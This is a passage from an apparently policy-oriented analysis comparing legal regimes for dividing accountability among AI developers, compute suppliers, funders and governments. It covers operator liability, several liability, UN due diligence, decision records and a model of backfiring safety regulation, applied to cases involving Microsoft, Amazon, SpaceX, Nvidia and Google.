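The table shows what each measure would require of a company that only supplies computing power, and doesn't develop or sell the model.

| Measure | During training | While hosting a model | At release | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department rule | Identify foreign customers and report their large training runs | Identify foreign customers | Nothing | Still a proposal in March 2025 |
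| SB 1047 | Identify customers, keep records, be able to shut down | Be able to shut down | Nothing | Vetoed in 2024 |
| SB 53 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | In force |
| RAISE Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing | Takes effect in January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Security, through the developer's contract | Security, through the developer's contract | Nothing | In force, with duties phased in |
| Product Liability Directive | Probably nothing | Possible liability for defective hosting | Nothing | Covers products marketed after 9 December 2026 |

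A practical reason for the focus on training is that a provider can notice it, since it takes a great deal of computing in one place for weeks or months. A release may need no new computers, because a developer can change who has access to a model that is already running. The provider might see only an increase in traffic.

Rules about training can still affect a release indirectly, because a regulator that learns of a large training run while it is happening has time to ask for test results before the launch. But the regulator has to act on that information, and the reports under the Commerce Department's proposal would not have included any safety test results.

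Hosting is a better point at which to place a duty on the provider, because it continues after a model's release and the provider can stop it. SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run models. A law that also required operators to carry out a shutdown would need to specify who can order one and how the operator can tell which of the customer's models the order covers.

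## Proposals for dividing accountability, applied to the cases

Current law places very few duties on suppliers and funders when a developer releases a model. At least five proposals would divide accountability more clearly. Exclusive operator liability and liability in proportion to fault determine who pays after something goes wrong. The others, on control, human rights and decision records, mostly cover what companies should do beforehand, so a country could adopt more than one.

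### Responsibility for the choices a party controls

Dries Buytaert, founder of the web-publishing software Drupal, argues in *Responsibility follows control* (2026) that responsibility for harm should fall on whoever controlled the relevant choices. A model developer controls training, testing and release. A company that builds a product on the model controls which data and tools the product can reach and which actions need a person's approval. Users control whether they deliberately misuse it. Several of them can be responsible for the same incident, because each had a separate chance to prevent it.

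Buytaert compares this to road safety in the United States. Manufacturers certify that their cars meet government standards, and drivers have to pass a test. Bars need a licence, and in many states a bar can be liable for serving a visibly drunk customer who later hurts somebody. The bar's staff can see the customer's condition and refuse the next drink. A cloud company that has received a credible report about a dangerous model is in a similar position, while a chip maker is more like the brewery, which never meets the customer.

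The best argument for this proposal is that it gives each party a duty it can carry out. Drupal's developers answer for how they handle a report of a security flaw, which they control, but not for a fraudulent website that runs on their software, because they can't control what people publish with it.

Buytaert thinks a government should rarely block a release. He would require clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger instead of moving access elsewhere. A supplier could apply the same two tests before cutting off a developer. The weakness Amazon found in Claude Fable 5 would probably not meet the first, since weaker models could find the same software flaws. SpaceX would have trouble meeting the second if Anthropic could move a dangerous model to another company's servers.

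The main objection is that the principle works best when each choice clearly belongs to somebody, while the hard cases involve influence over somebody else's choice. The Defense Department never controlled Anthropic's safeguards, but it threatened to punish the company for keeping them. If responsibility depended only on control, a funder that paid for a dangerous release could reply that the developer was free to refuse. Buytaert accepts that control isn't all that matters, but his essay assigns no duties to funders or compute providers.

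### A single liable operator, as in nuclear law

Nuclear law takes the opposite approach. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable to the victims of an accident, even if it was not careless. A company that sold the plant a faulty valve normally owes the victims nothing. The operator can recover what it paid only from a supplier whose contract allows it or from a person who caused the damage on purpose. In return, the operator's liability is usually capped, and the operator must carry insurance or set money aside.

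Cristian Trout suggested a similar rule for AI in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). Developers of frontier models would be exclusively liable for catastrophic losses, up to a limit, and would have to insure against them.

This rule helps victims because they know whom to sue and don't have to work out which of five companies made the mistake. Suppliers also don't each need insurance against the same accident. Under the rule, Microsoft could have sat on a joint safety board with OpenAI without worrying that its notes would appear in a lawsuit.

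Suppliers seem to care about this protection. In 2010, India passed a law that let a nuclear operator recover money from suppliers of defective equipment. American and French companies built no reactors there while it was in force, although the price of their reactors was also a problem. India's parliament dropped the provision in December 2025.

The main objection to making the operator solely liable is that it may run out of money. Japanese law made the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) solely liable for the 2011 Fukushima disaster. Thousands of people sued the reactor suppliers, but a Tokyo court dismissed the case in 2016 because of this rule. The law had required TEPCO to have 120 billion yen of cover for the plant. TEPCO has paid more than 10 trillion yen in compensation, which it could do only because the Japanese state rescued it. An AI developer without such support would have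 gone bankrupt and left victims uncompensated.

It is also unclear who the "operator" of an AI model is. Nuclear law can define the operator as whoever holds the plant's licence, but the United States doesn't license frontier models. Microsoft would have been the sensible choice when it put GPT-4 into Bing in India. When Amazon sells Claude through its own cloud, the operator could be either Amazon or Anthropic.

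### Liability in proportion to fault

Courts can instead apply several liability, under which each wrongdoer pays only for its own share of the fault. Florida, where Megan Garcia sued Google, has used this rule in most negligence cases since 2006. California, where Suzanne Adams's estate is suing Microsoft, has had a mixed rule since 1986. A careless defendant there may have to pay all of a family's financial losses, but only its own share of losses such as grief.

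The argument for dividing accountability by fault is that it is fairer than making one company pay for everything. A party that contributed little pays little, and a court can consider everything that bears on blame, including what the party knew and whether it could have stopped the release.

However, there is no good way to measure fault. A jury that found Microsoft 20% responsible for a launch could just as easily have said 10% or 35%, and no calculation would show which was right. Suppliers and their insurers would struggle to price that risk. Victims also go without full compensation when the party with the largest share of fault can't pay.

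### A hypothetical loss of $100 million

Suppose a model causes a loss of $100 million. The developer is 80% at fault and can pay only $50 million. A supplier with plenty of money is 20% at fault. The victim did nothing wrong.

| Rule | Developer pays | Supplier pays | Victim recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the developer is liable | $50 million | Nothing | $50 million |
| Several liability | $50 million | $20 million | $70 million |
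| Joint and several liability | $50 million | $50 million | $100 million |

Under several liability, the developer owes $80 million but can't pay $30 million of it, so the victim never receives that money. Under joint and several liability, the supplier pays that $30 million on top of its own share. The supplier is legally entitled to recover it from the developer, but the developer has no money left.

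This is hard on the supplier, which pays two and a half times its share. But otherwise the missing $30 million would fall on the victim, who was not at fault. Some states compromise by applying joint and several liability only to parties above a certain share of the fault. In Texas the threshold is generally 50%, so this supplier would owe only its own share, $20 million.

The three results differ only because the developer can't pay the full claim. If the law had required it to carry $100 million in insurance, the victim would recover everything under any of the rules. Anthropic could easily pay this claim from the money it raised by listing its shares. The choice of rule matters more for small developers, and for disasters too large for even OpenAI or Anthropic to cover.

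### Whether the supplier asks questions

The same supplier could ask to see the developer's safety tests before it agrees to host the model. Whether it asks depends partly on who will pay for the damage if the model turns out to be dangerous.

If only the developer is liable, a supplier can review the developer's test results and pass on a warning without legal risk, but doing so saves it no money because it would owe no damages either way. Its reputation may give it some reason to review them, and so may its investment, if its stake in the developer is as large as Amazon's in Anthropic.

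Several liability gives the supplier a financial reason to take care, because each percentage point of fault costs it $1 million in this example. If reading the tests and acting on them would cut its share from 20% to 5%, it would save $15 million. But if it read them, found a serious problem and did nothing, a jury might raise its share to 40%. A supplier that doesn't expect to act on bad results is therefore better off not reading the tests, unless courts count deliberate ignorance as fault.

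Under joint and several liability, the supplier owes $50 million whether its share of the fault is 1%, 20% or 50%, because the developer can pay only the other $50 million. Being somewhat more careful saves the supplier nothing unless it avoids fault completely. It could do that by being extremely careful or by staying so far from the model that nobody could blame it. For a company that rents out computers, staying away is much cheaper. The rule would give the supplier a reason to check the developer's insurance before signing a contract, but the supplier might also refuse to serve any developer that wasn't already rich.

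These problems would shrink if the law protected suppliers that review a model, as the lender exemption protects banks that inspect a borrower. But under joint and several liability, a supplier might still worry that a jury would decide it hadn't done enough.

### Causing, contributing to and being linked to harm

Human-rights due diligence starts from how a company is connected to harm. The United Nations set out the idea in its *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011), which ask businesses to find out how they affect people's rights and to act on what they find. What a company should do depends on its connection to the harm:

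- A company that causes harm should stop, and should help to put the harm right.
- A company that contributes to harm should stop contributing, use its leverage to reduce whatever harm remains, and help to put right what it contributed to.
- A company that has done neither, but whose products, services or operations are directly linked to the harm through a business relationship, should try to prevent or reduce it.

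Leverage means the ability to change the harmful practices of whoever is responsible. A company that has leverage should use it, and one that lacks it should try to gain it, for example by acting with others. If that fails, the company should consider ending the relationship, after weighing whether leaving would hurt people. Ruggie (2016), who led the drafting of the principles, wrote in a letter that leaving must be an option, particularly when severe abuses continue and no progress is evident within a reasonable time. While a company stays, it should be able to show what it is doing about the problem.

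In January 2026 the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, approved guidance that applies this approach to AI. OECD (2026) includes compute providers, cloud companies, semiconductor manufacturers and investors among the "suppliers of AI inputs" that should carry out due diligence. Similarly, *Rights-Respecting Investment in Technology Companies*, from the UN human rights office's B-Tech project, says that investors have this responsibility at every stage of a company's life.

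The main strength of due diligence is that it requires companies to look into their customers' models, so Nvidia or SpaceX could not satisfy it by saying they knew nothing about them. It also gives a supplier steps to take before cutting off a customer. Even a company with no votes or veto can ask questions, offer help or approach the developer together with other suppliers.

The main objection to this approach is that little compels companies to follow it. The UN principles are separate from legal liability, and the OECD describes its standards as voluntary. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups, calls the OECD guidance a useful resource in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, but says it fails to identify many of the risks AI poses to people and the environment. Most of the guidance's practical examples are about companies that build and run AI systems, although it expects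 suppliers to carry out due diligence too. Governments could make some of this compulsory. According to CADE's *OHCHR calls for continuous human rights checks across AI lifecycle*, the UN human rights office says states must regulate private companies across the AI value chain, including infrastructure providers.

It is also hard to separate contributing to harm from being linked to it, and the distinction matters because only a company that contributes is expected to help the victims. Google would presumably say that its cloud service merely linked it to Character.AI, while Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build the product. Because the UN principles count omissions as well as actions, a supplier that learns of severe harm and carries on as before could arguably move from being linked to contributing, but the principles don't define the point at which this happens.

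### Published decision records

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers record every important decision about a frontier model before carrying it out. The record would state who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made it, and whether anyone could still stop or undo it. The developer would later add what happened. These records would cover the release and earlier choices, such as which tests to run and which incidents to treat as minor.

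The public would see a summary with the names of the person who made the decision and any senior person who overrode a warning. The summary would also show whether anyone challenged the decision, but only an independent supervisor would see the objectors' names, so that junior staff could object without being punished.

Each developer would also publish a "governance map" showing who can stop a training run or a release, who can overrule them, and which body must be told when that happens. In time, Rosenbacke and colleagues want the independent supervisor to have the power to stop training runs and releases. All the developers would pay into a fund that covers the supervisor's costs, so that no developer could stop paying a supervisor it disliked.

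The best argument for keeping records is that a developer can start next week, without a new law or any agreement with its rivals. Records would also have settled several open questions in the recent cases. A governance map would have shown whether the joint safety board of OpenAI and Microsoft could block a launch, and a record from May 2024 might well have shown whether Microsoft approved GPT-4o knowing that OpenAI had shortened its tests. Nobody outside the two companies can answer either question for certain.

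Rosenbacke and colleagues also want investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers to make independent supervision a condition of their money, insurance cover, computing power and business. SpaceX would then enforce an independent supervisor's judgement about Anthropic's models, which seems safer than relying on Elon Musk's view of what harms humanity.

The governance map proposal doesn't include publishing the conditions that suppliers and funders attach to their support for developers. The map would presumably show a supplier's contractual right to block a release, but it would leave out a threat to withhold the next payment. Adding such conditions would be a small change and would help outsiders understand contracts such as SpaceX's lease, which neither company has published in full.

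The main objection is that people whose names are on a decision may choose whatever is easiest to defend, as a surgeon can keep a low death rate by refusing the sickest patients. Rosenbacke and colleagues raise this problem and would judge the process rather than the outcome, which they admit only reduces it. Lawyers would probably also edit the records until they contained very little information. The case for the proposal rests on comparisons with banking, aviation and medicine, and nobody has tried the proposal at a frontier developer. Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for this kind of decision review, so they have a stake in the idea.

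### When a duty on one party makes a product less safe

A rule aimed at one company can change what the others do. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, built a mathematical model of this. It has a regulator, a developer that makes a general-purpose AI model, and a specialist company that adapts it, for example to summarise doctors' notes. In the simplest version, safety is a single number that starts at zero, and events happen in this order:

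1. The regulator sets a minimum safety level for the developer, the specialist or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue.
3. The developer brings the product to a safety level *b*₀, at a cost of *c*₀*b*₀².
4. The specialist raises it to a final level *b*₁, at a cost of *c*₁(*b*₁ − *b*₀)².
5. The product earns *r* × *b*₁, so a safer product earns more. The developer gets a share *d* of this and the specialist gets the rest.

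If either company walks away, both get nothing. Costs rise with the square of the effort, so the last improvements are the most expensive. Without regulation, the developer stops at *b*₀ = *dr*/2*c*₀, and the specialist adds (1 − *d*)*r*/2*c*₁.

Suppose *c*₀, *c*₁ and *r* are all 1 and the companies split revenue equally. Each contributes 0.25, so the product reaches a safety level of 0.50, and each company earns a profit of 0.1875.

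Now the regulator requires the specialist, but not the developer, to reach at least 0.49, a level the product already exceeds. Because the developer knows the specialist must reach 0.49 whatever happens, it spends nothing on safety. The specialist has to do all the safety work, which reduces its profit to 0.0049, still slightly better than walking away. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, and the product ends up at 0.49, less safe than it was without the rule. In Laufer and colleagues' own example, the companies also bargain over the split, and safety again falls from 0.50 to 0.49.

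The drop can be larger. If the companies split revenue equally, any minimum between 0.375 and 0.50 makes the product less safe than no minimum would, by almost a quarter at worst. Laufer and colleagues proved that some minimum will reduce safety however the companies divide the revenue, as long as both get some of it. This happens only when the minimum applies to the specialist alone and is lower than the safety level the two companies would have reached without it. A stricter minimum can't have this effect, because any product they still sell has to meet it.

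Rules for both companies can leave everyone better off by letting each company rely on the other. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and each company's profit rises to 0.25. They wouldn't have managed this on their own, because once the developer had paid for its part, the specialist would have earned more by doing less than it had promised.

Neither of the two companies in the model is a compute provider or a funder. The closest match would treat a cloud company as the one that acts first, by protecting the AI model from theft and checking its customers, and the developer as the one that acts second. A weak duty on the developer alone might then lead the cloud company to spend less on security. This could happen only if the company acting first was already doing something for safety, and Nvidia, for example, never ran safety tests that it could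 withdraw.

The model also assumes that customers pay more for a safer product, which is doubtful when they can't see how safe it is. It covers minimum standards, not liability, so it doesn't show that making only the developer pay for harm would backfire. Benjamin Laufer says in Fast Company Middle East's *Should AI companies be able to outsource safety?* that the model doesn't measure any existing law or show whether policymakers should use liability, audits or taxes. It is best read as a warning to consider how everyone else will respond before placing a duty on one company.

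### The cases side by side

The table compares the main cases. As far as is known, SpaceX and Nvidia have not tried to stop a release, so for them the last column gives the likely effect if they withdrew their support.

| Party and case | What it could do | What it knew | What it did | Likely alternative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, GPT-4 in Bing in India | Decide what ran in its own product | OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test | Went ahead before the joint review | No test, or a later one |
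| Microsoft, launch of GPT-4o | Perhaps object, perhaps block | Allegedly, that OpenAI had cut its testing short | Allegedly signed off | Unclear, since OpenAI might have launched anyway |
| Amazon, Claude Fable 5 | Warn, or pause its own sales if its contract allowed | What its researchers had found | Told Anthropic, then the government | Probably some restriction later that summer |
| SpaceX, Anthropic's lease | End the lease with 90 days' notice from early 2027 | That AI can be dangerous, but probably little about any one model | Kept supplying | Tighter limits on using Claude, with the newest model moved elsewhere |
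| Nvidia, chips and shares | Delay chips or withhold money | Little about any one model | Supplied and invested, with no known conditions on releases | Slower growth for the developer, but no cancelled release |
| Defense Department, Claude | Buy elsewhere, or penalise Anthropic | Anthropic's written reasons for its limits | Demanded that Anthropic drop two limits, then excluded it | Claude in military use with both limits |
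| National Science Foundation, Ai2's models | Set the terms of the award | No particular danger, as far as is known | Required full openness | Ai2 would probably have published anyway |
| Google, Character.AI | Refuse cloud services or the licence deal | Its own research on a similar model | Supplied computing, then paid for a licence and rehired the founders | The app was already online, and another cloud could probably have run it |

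Microsoft's test in India is the only case in which an outside party had the power, had reportedly heard a warning and made the release decision itself. In most other cases, at least one of these conditions is missing or disputed.

### Which party each proposal would reach

Buytaert's principle clearly covers Microsoft's test in India. It would also make Amazon responsible for its own sales of Fable 5, but not for Anthropic's. If the principle extends to compute providers at all, SpaceX would be responsible for continuing to run a model after a serious warning. Nvidia would have modest new duties if it bought Hugging Face, because Buytaert wants distributors to check where a model came from and whether anyone has tampered with its files. These duties wouldn't require Nvidia to judge whether the model was dangerous.

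Under exclusive operator liability, almost none of these outside parties would be liable. Garcia would have had no claim against Google, and Adams's estate would have none against Microsoft. Garcia would still have had a claim against Character Technologies, so protecting Google would have cost her nothing if Character Technologies had enough money or insurance to pay her damages. Microsoft would be liable for Bing in India only if the law treated the company that sells the product as the operator.

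Under liability in proportion to fault, Google and Microsoft would be liable if the claimants proved their allegations. SpaceX and Nvidia would probably not be liable on the known facts, since neither appears to have ignored a warning about a particular model. Government immunity would mostly protect the Defense Department and the National Science Foundation, whatever their share of the fault.

Due diligence covers every company in the table. Microsoft would count as causing any harm from its own test, while SpaceX and Nvidia would normally count as only linked to what Anthropic's models do. Government bodies come under a separate part of the UN principles, on the state's duty to protect people's rights.

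Decision records may be the best of the five proposals for dealing with governments. Rosenbacke and colleagues want every military programme that deploys a frontier model to keep one, and want legislatures to attach this requirement to the programmes' budgets. The contents could be secret if necessary, but the record's existence would be public. If Anthropic had dropped its limits in February 2026, a record could have shown Congress who demanded the change and who warned against it. A court might still have been unable to order the Pentagon to pay, but officials could not later have denied knowing about the warnings.

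### Where the proposals disagree

Exclusive operator liability is incompatible with liability in proportion to fault, because only the second lets a victim sue the supplier. A compromise would have the developer pay the victim and then recover part of the money from any supplier at fault. But this would remove much of the protection that makes the nuclear rule attractive to suppliers, as India's law did. It also would not help the victim in the $100 million example unless the developer could borrow against its claim against the supplier.

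The proposals also disagree about whether a supplier is responsible for leverage it doesn't use. Under the UN principles, a company with leverage over a harmful partner should use it, so SpaceX would have to justify doing nothing. A court dividing fault would usually ask first whether SpaceX had a legal duty to act. Rosenbacke and colleagues would give the decision to a supervisor who doesn't compete with the developer. This seems the most sensible approach for SpaceX, which has its own models to sell, but no such supervisor exists yet, so a supplier that sees something dangerous has to decide for itself whom to tell and when to withdraw.

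Liability can also discourage honest records, because a company that might have to pay for the whole of a loss has a strong reason to keep its doubts out of writing. American law deals with a similar problem in aviation by barring federal investigators' accident reports from use in lawsuits for damages. Legislators could protect decision records in the same way, but victims would then lose what might be their best evidence. Under exclusive operator liability, suppliers could be more candid because nothing they wrote could make them liable to the victim, but that rule also gives them the least reason to look for problems.

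The last disagreement is whether a company should withdraw when withdrawing changes nothing. Buytaert would block a release only if doing so reduced the danger, and by that standard Amazon could keep selling a dangerous model that customers could easily buy from Google. Under the UN principles, a company should stop contributing to harm even if another company takes its place. Buytaert's test makes sense for a government deciding whether to ban a model, because a useless ban has drawbacks and no benefits. But if a seller uses the test as an excuse, Thompson's objection to the excuse from alternative cause applies, since Google could say the same about Amazon.
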